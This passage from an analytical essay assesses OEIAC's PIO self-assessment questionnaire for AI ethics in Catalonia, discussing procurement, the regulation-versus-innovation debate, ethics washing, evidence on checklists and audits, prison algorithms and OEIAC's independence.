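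However, enforcement depends heavily on the wording. "The supplier shall respect privacy" is nearly as hard to enforce as the principle itself, whereas both sides can check whether the supplier met a deadline for handing over a log. OEIAC's fairness clause requires the supplier to put the system through bias detection and mitigation. Unless the buyer adds a maximum acceptable difference between groups of pupils, the supplier could run the tests, make a small correction and still deliver a biased system. A contract also mainly binds the parties who sign it. A pupil whose data a stranger has read may have rights under the GDPR, but usually cannot sue over a clause between the school and the supplier.

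Bargaining power is the harder problem. A single secondary school that asks a large software company to change its standard terms will probably be told to accept them or go without the product. If teachers use a free chatbot, they may have no chance to negotiate its terms. A school can also only threaten to walk away if it can manage without the product, so Sabater's warnings about over-dependence apply to commercial negotiations too.

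Schools could bargain better by buying together. If the Catalan education department wrote the access log into a tender for hundreds of schools, every bidder would have to offer it or lose a large sale. Sabater's advice to refuse software is therefore most realistic for large public buyers. Small buyers need either a joint purchase or a law that entitles them to the documentation.

### The Zaragoza debate

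If buyers and lawmakers ask more of suppliers, an obvious objection is that innovation will suffer. Sabater took this up on 4 July 2025 in Zaragoza, where he coordinated a debate at a summer school for teachers and researchers. He put three questions to the speakers:

- How can regulation give priority to fundamental rights in AI development without falling into the "false dichotomy" between regulation and innovation?
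- Which regulations or policies have shown that responsible innovation can put the public interest before profit, without giving in to competitive pressure from China or the United States?
- When the United States favours flexibility, what could keep international cooperation on AI from becoming a race to the bottom on rights?

The opening question is worded as if the trade-off between digital regulation and innovation were false, so a speaker who thinks it is real has to reject the question first. Casanovas, one of the speakers, traces the idea to the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who wrote an article on the "false choice" between the two. He says Bradford wants Europe to enforce its digital rules more firmly, because the big technology companies cannot afford to lose the European market.

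Casanovas published his own answers as an essay. He is less confident than Bradford about Europe's position, and writes that after its response to Trump's tariffs, Europe is in no position to lecture others. On fundamental rights, he argues that people need to rethink what regulating means. He wants rules to develop from the bottom up, in the places where people build and use AI. He also wants ethics to be central again, and metrics to show whether the rules work. He takes enforceable law as given but doubts that it is enough.

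As proven examples, Sabater offers civic technology such as Ushahidi, a platform people use in crises and disasters, and standards that manufacturers develop within their own data systems. These are not regulations or policies that have put the public interest before profit. He concedes that nobody has yet settled how to measure whether this approach works. For international cooperation, he recommends self-regulation and co-regulation, including sandboxes, where companies test AI under an authority's supervision. He doesn't explain how these would restrain a country that prefers weaker rules.

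Casanovas also has a useful term, "legal over-compliance", for a problem that Sabater's argument leaves out. Some organisations follow the letter of the law, or even exceed it, to protect their investments and draw attention away from their ethical obligations. They can therefore use law to avoid ethics, as well as ethics to avoid law. Casanovas gives the example of banks and the service they owe to all their customers.

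The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo challenges the "false dichotomy" more directly. In Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she argues that the Act overregulates and places excessive demands on high-risk systems, and that the Omnibus has only delayed the problem. The same standards have to cover healthcare, policing and education, so a standard that works in one field may be almost meaningless in another. Too few assessment bodies can handle several sets of EU rules at once. Companies that enter a sandbox submit to close scrutiny and get little more than guidance and some protection from fines. She approves of the new ban on intimate images because it deals with a specific problem.

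Raposo gives no figures for companies that left Europe or products that never appeared, so her essay doesn't show how much innovation the Act has prevented. But her argument holds even if regulation and innovation aren't opposites, as long as a particular rule takes a start-up months of legal work and protects nobody. Calling the choice between regulation and innovation a false dichotomy doesn't help identify such rules. Sabater could accept this and still favour strict rules where they prevent harm.

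Raposo also thinks complexity favours those with enough lawyers, money and time. The Good Lobby, a civic organisation, shares that concern but draws a different conclusion. It argues that the important questions are who can realistically comply, who can understand the rules and who gets left out, rather than whether regulation or innovation should prevail. A free questionnaire with examples beside the legal references should make the rules easier for a small organisation to understand, but the organisation still has to pay for the tests, the documentation and often a lawyer.

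## Does the approach escape the charge of "ethics washing"?

Ethics washing means talking about ethics without changing conduct. One complaint is that companies do this to dissuade lawmakers from regulating them, and another is that organisations do it to look responsible. The PIO model does well against the first complaint and much less well against the second.

### Ethics in place of law

In *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation* (2018), the technology policy scholar Ben Wagner made the political complaint that ethics had become the easy alternative to binding rules. He also argued that vague commitments let companies pick whichever values suited them. You On AI's *Ethics Washing* credits the philosopher Thomas Metzinger with coining the term "ethics washing", but it was already in Wagner's subtitle.

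Metzinger sat on the expert group behind the European Commission's 2019 "Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI". In a newspaper article that April, *Ethics washing made in Europe*, he complained that only four of the group's 52 members were ethicists. His job had been to draft "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, such as autonomous weapons and social scoring by the state. The final text called them "critical concerns" instead. *Thinking About 'Ethics' in the Ethics of AI* (2020), an essay in the Catalan journal *Revista IDEES*, criticised the guidelines less harshly but raised a similar concern. It argued that because the guidelines relied on self-regulation, politicians and companies could pay lip service to them with easy measures such as symbolic advisory boards, and it called for "hard" laws as well.

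OEIAC built the PIO model on these same guidelines, which it describes as the model's framework document in an undated, unsigned note, *Sobre “AI ethics shopping”*. So the questionnaire is based on guidelines that one of their drafters called ethics washing.

That is less serious than it sounds, because a law did follow. The AI Act now bans social scoring, one of the red lines Metzinger lost, but it excludes military uses, so it doesn't cover autonomous weapons. OEIAC rebuilt its questionnaire around the Act and has complained that the Act is too weak, which suggests that it doesn't want ethics to replace law.

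Sabater does not appear to have spoken or written publicly about ethics washing by name. OEIAC's note deals with a related problem, "ethics shopping", which it defines as choosing the ethics that best justifies what an organisation already does, instead of changing what it does to fit an ethics that society accepts. OEIAC considers this less serious than evading ethics altogether, or than "ethics dumping", where an organisation collects data abroad in ways that would be unacceptable at home and then imports the results. Its main objection to ethics shopping is that if two companies each choose their own principles, nobody can tell which of them behaves better.

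A fixed questionnaire is a decent safeguard against picking and choosing principles, since every user gets the same seven and can't drop one, such as privacy, because it is inconvenient. Users can still choose the interpretations that suit them, though, because they decide what counts as a yes and which questions are "not applicable".

Wagner also proposed six conditions that ethics should meet to be more than an escape from regulation. The PIO model meets three of them fairly well: it has a stable list of standards, it does not substitute ethics for fundamental rights, and OEIAC explains how the model relates to the law. It helps with a fourth, openness about how decisions were reached, only if the organisation records and shares its reasons. It does not itself provide for the other two, participation by outsiders and independent oversight.

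### Ethics as display

In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019), the philosopher Brent Mittelstadt explains why good intentions might change so little. Many AI ethics principles resemble those of medical ethics, which work tolerably well for doctors because, he argues, medicine has four things that AI development lacks. Doctors share an aim with their patients and owe them a duty of care, whereas a developer must also satisfy an employer and shareholders. Medicine has a long professional history, with detailed norms of good conduct. Its methods for turning principles into practice, such as ethics committees, are tried and tested. And a doctor who betrays a patient can lose the licence to practise.

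The PIO model supplies a method, though not yet a proven one. It can't create a professional licence that its users could lose, as doctors can. Some of those users are still closer to medicine than a software company is. A school, for example, already has a duty of care towards its pupils, which its supplier usually does not have.

In *From ethics washing to ethics bashing* (2020), the legal scholar Elettra Bietti argues against dismissing ethics as public relations and treating law as all that matters, a reaction she calls "ethics bashing". In her view, it shares a mistake with ethics washing, since both treat ethics as an instrument. Moral reasoning also has value as a way of working out what to do, and people need it to judge laws as much as companies' promises. The legal scholar Alessandro Mantelero, whom OEIAC lists among its collaborators, took a similar position at a workshop for university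 ethics committees in Catalonia. According to APDCAT, the Catalan data protection authority, he defended an ethical approach that goes beyond regulation.

Bietti's defense of ethics as an activity doesn't extend to any particular tool, and a questionnaire could encourage moral reasoning or replace it with box-ticking.

The PIO model has advantages over a statement of values. A colleague can dispute the answer to a specific question, the legal references show which questions reflect a legal duty, and a list of points for improvement is uncomfortable to ignore if the board knows it exists. An organisation that only wanted to look good could write a page about its values in an afternoon and would have little reason to work through the whole questionnaire.

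The approach has equally clear weaknesses. The organisation answers the questions itself and need not publish its responses, and the tool imposes no penalty for bad or false ones. OEIAC describes no routine check on the declaration of truthfulness that the organisation signs.

But a school that fills in the questionnaire and shows nobody the result is not ethics washing, because it deceives no one, though it may be wasting its time. The risk comes when it shows the badge to people who have never seen the answers. Parents who find it on the website of the school with the AI tutor would see some colours, but would not learn that nobody knows who has read their children's data. Publishing the answers next to the badge would remove much of this problem at almost no cost.

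OEIAC defends checklists in its 2025 activity report. It argues that AI systems are complex and that a checklist makes people consider consequences that are not obvious at first. It says checklists also help people find risks before harm occurs and document what they have done to comply with the law, and that wide adoption can build trust in the technology and among the public. OEIAC adds that checklists can spare organisations controversy, lawsuits and reputational damage, and may even give them a competitive advantage.

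The argument about overlooked consequences is the best of these, and the invented school's missing access log illustrates it. Concern for reputation can also motivate ethics washing, because a company can protect its reputation by fixing its system or, more cheaply, by displaying a badge. OEIAC says checklists "can" bring most of these benefits, but gives no measurements of whether they do.

### Do codes and checklists change what people do?

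The best-known experiment on a code of ethics in computing had a discouraging result. Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested the code of the ACM, the main professional association for computing. They gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short scenarios, each with an ethical choice. They told some participants to consider the code and left the others without it. The two groups' answers did not differ detectably.

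The experiment is old, and it measured what people said they would do in a fictional scenario. It also tested a general code, which is much closer to a list of principles than to the PIO model. It is therefore stronger evidence for Sabater's complaint about principles than against his remedy.

Checklists have a better record, at least in surgery, though the evidence is mixed. Alex Haynes and colleagues (2009) introduced a 19-item safety checklist in eight hospitals around the world. Deaths fell from 1.5% of patients to 0.8%, and serious complications from 11% to 7%. The study had no control group, so part of the fall may have had other causes. David Urbach and colleagues (2014) found little improvement at 101 hospitals in Ontario, where the government had pushed hospitals to adopt such checklists. Deaths went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, although the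 hospitals reported using the checklist nearly all the time.

A checklist may matter less than how people use it. In the earlier study, teams had training and feedback, and staff read the items aloud in front of colleagues who could object. The PIO model is much longer, and one person can fill it in alone. Surgeons also have a count of patient deaths, and OEIAC has no comparable measure.

Research on AI ethics tools rarely counts harms. In *Ethics Washing*, a post about a university journal club, Payberah asks whether these toolkits protect society or just let people tick a box. One of the papers the club discussed, by Sonja Rattay and colleagues (2025), followed a large European city's administration as it tried to bring an ethics toolkit into its daily work. The toolkit's effects were not the intended ones. It unsettled who was responsible for what and left technical staff with moral questions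 that they had neither the mandate nor the support to settle. Rattay and colleagues call the result "moral stress".

This is an ethnographic study of one organisation, so it can't show how common the problem is, but the risk it describes also applies to the school. A mathematics teacher who learns from the questionnaire that the supplier has no access log will be worried but unable to act unless the head teacher backs a refusal to sign.

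Jhessica Silva and colleagues (2025) examined usefulness more directly in *AI Ethics Tools in Language Models*. They picked four of the 213 tools in the literature and tried them with developers of Portuguese language models, over 35 hours of interviews. One was ALTAI, a self-assessment list similar to the PIO model, which Metzinger's expert group produced to go with its guidelines. The tools helped developers with general ethical considerations, but they missed features such as idioms and did not help identify harms specific to Portuguese. A general questionnaire seems to find general problems, so OEIAC's separate versions for health and education are sensible, but nobody seems to have tested whether they find more.

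Outside audits are the obvious alternative, and New York City has tried to make them compulsory. Since July 2023 it has enforced a law requiring employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get a yearly bias audit from an independent auditor, publish a summary and notify candidates. In *Null Compliance*, Lucas Wright, Roxana Mika Muenster, Briana Vecchione and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

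The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. An employer with no audit on its website may have no such tool, may have decided that its tool doesn't count, or may be ignoring the law, and an outsider cannot tell which. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". The city's enforcement did not resolve this uncertainty. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while state auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

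The New York case weakens the simple view that self-assessment is ethics washing and audits are the solution. An outside audit can be nearly as meaningless as a badge if the audited organisation decides whether the rule applies to it and the regulator barely checks.

### What is known about the PIO model's effects

OEIAC's activity report for 2025 lists dozens of events and, under the heading "Impact", gives the number of participants, the organisers and the territory for each. Five were training sessions on the PIO model itself, with 145 participants in total, for a rural tourism association, a lawyers' cooperative, social-economy organisations, a women's foundation and a private school. Far more people attended broader sessions on responsible AI or the AI Act, including two with 300 participants each at Caixa d'Enginyers, a cooperative bank, and one with 256 for ACCIÓ, the Catalan agency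 for business competitiveness.

These figures show only how many people heard about the questionnaire. The report doesn't say how many assessments were completed, how many systems organisations changed or dropped as a result, or how many harms were avoided, and no such figures seem to be public. OEIAC expects training to have a "multiplier effect", as participants spread good practice in their own organisations, but it gives no evidence that this has happened.

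A near-exception came in July 2025, when a start-up called Mathew asked OEIAC to evaluate its AI product for education, and OEIAC met the whole team of 12. OEIAC presents this as the start of a new line of work in evaluating tools directly, but does not report what it found or whether Mathew changed anything.

The questionnaire may still have an effect, since an organisation could fix a problem and tell no one. But OEIAC runs the tool on its own website, so it could presumably count how many users reach the last step without revealing who they are.

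### The prison algorithms

In Resolution 921/XIV, from the legislature that ended in March 2024, the Catalan parliament called for OEIAC to approve prison algorithms in advance, a much stronger check than self-assessment. The resolution puts political pressure on the government but does not give OEIAC a legal veto. In May 2025, CAPCIT, the parliament's advisory council on science and technology, cited the resolution in *IA: reptes i oportunitats*, a report on AI and public authorities. In its summary of the year, OEIAC describes this as CAPCIT recommending prior approval, but the passage OEIAC quotes only recounts what parliament had already urged.

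There is no public sign that OEIAC has examined a prison algorithm. Its 2025 activity report describes the citation as a success and lists training for police commanders, but no prison review.

There may have been little to examine. The best-documented candidate is a project for the Mas d'Enric prison near Tarragona, which was meant to predict security incidents, classify inmates by risk, and analyse video with facial recognition. In January 2024, somebody asked the Justice Department for documents on the data and algorithms. The department refused, and the requester complained to GAIP, Catalonia's commission for access to public information. According to GAIP's *Resolució 407/2024* (2024), the department replied that the documents did not exist because the project had only reached the concept stage. Also that January, a motion published by CUP (2024), a left-wing pro-independence party,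 called on the government not to restart any pilot of this kind. It is unclear whether the Mas d'Enric project prompted Resolution 921/XIV.

The resolution, as quoted, also concerns only algorithms that are not yet in use, so it leaves out RisCanvi, a statistical tool that Catalan prisons have used since 2009 to estimate inmates' risk of reoffending. It was Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, and not OEIAC, that audited RisCanvi from outside and published a critical report in 2024.

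If the government did send OEIAC a system to approve, the PIO model would not be enough, because the Justice Department would be answering questions about its own software. To approve a facial recognition system, somebody has to run it on images of people of different ages and skin colours and count the errors. The legal scholar Josep Cañabate Pérez, in *Auditoria i control dels sistemes d'intel·ligència artificial d'alt risc al sector públic* (2025), argues for independent audits that would cover social effects as well as technical ones. In his view, the AI Act's checks treat AI as a product and are poorly suited to public authorities.

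The Catalan government has taken the smaller step of publishing a list of systems. Its new public register, described in AOC's *The Government promotes the transparència of algorithms with a new public registry*, gives priority to systems that directly affect citizens and their rights. The Basque Country shows how little a register does by itself. According to El Salto's *Casi la mitad de los algoritmos del Gobierno Vasco usan Microsoft* (2026), there is no evidence of an audit for any of the 17 systems in the Basque government's catalogue, and the catalogue omits the systems that the Basque police use to score risks. If the Catalan register included each system's PIO answers, journalists and opposition politicians could at least check them.

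### Certification and independence

OEIAC also wants to open talks about a scheme to recognise or certify organisations that use the PIO model successfully. It lists this among the aims of its 2025 training sessions and reports no result. Certification could answer the charge that organisations use the model for show, but only if someone outside the organisation checks the evidence. A certificate based on the same unchecked answers would make the problem worse, because people trust a certificate more than a badge.

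EU lawmakers have already faced this problem with greenwashing, from which ethics washing gets its name. Since September 2026, EU consumer law has banned sustainability labels unless they are based on a certification scheme or come from a public authority. That rule probably does not cover a badge for AI ethics, but the reason for it applies to one equally.

OEIAC would also have to choose between roles. It now designs the questionnaire, promotes it, trains people to use it and advises organisations on AI. Certification bodies normally may not certify a management system they helped a client set up, because they would be assessing their own work. OEIAC could train organisations and leave certification to others, or the reverse.

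The crudest version of the ethics-washing charge is that technology companies pay for ethics research to keep regulators away, as a former MIT researcher alleged in eldiario.es' *Un investigador denuncia que Silicon Valley paga estudios sobre la ética*. OEIAC's start-up funding doesn't fit that description, but in 2025 the observatory produced a guide on AI and social inclusion with NTT Data, a technology company that has a member on the observatory's advisory board.

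OEIAC's dependence on the Catalan government is more serious. Government officials hold most of the seats on its monitoring commission, and in 2025 OEIAC helped to represent the government's AI strategy at the Mobile World Congress in Barcelona and joined the Catalan programme at the Osaka Expo. A government that wants to attract AI companies has some sincere reasons to fund an ethics observatory, but it also benefits from being able to cite one as evidence that it takes ethics seriously.

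A publicly funded body can still be independent. Courts and audit offices are publicly funded, but the law usually protects their leaders from dismissal and gives them the power to demand documents. Nothing OEIAC has published suggests that it has comparable protection, and its 2025 activity report has no accounts showing how much of its budget the government could withdraw. This hardly matters for a voluntary questionnaire, but it would matter a great deal if OEIAC had to tell the Justice Department that a prison could not use its new software.
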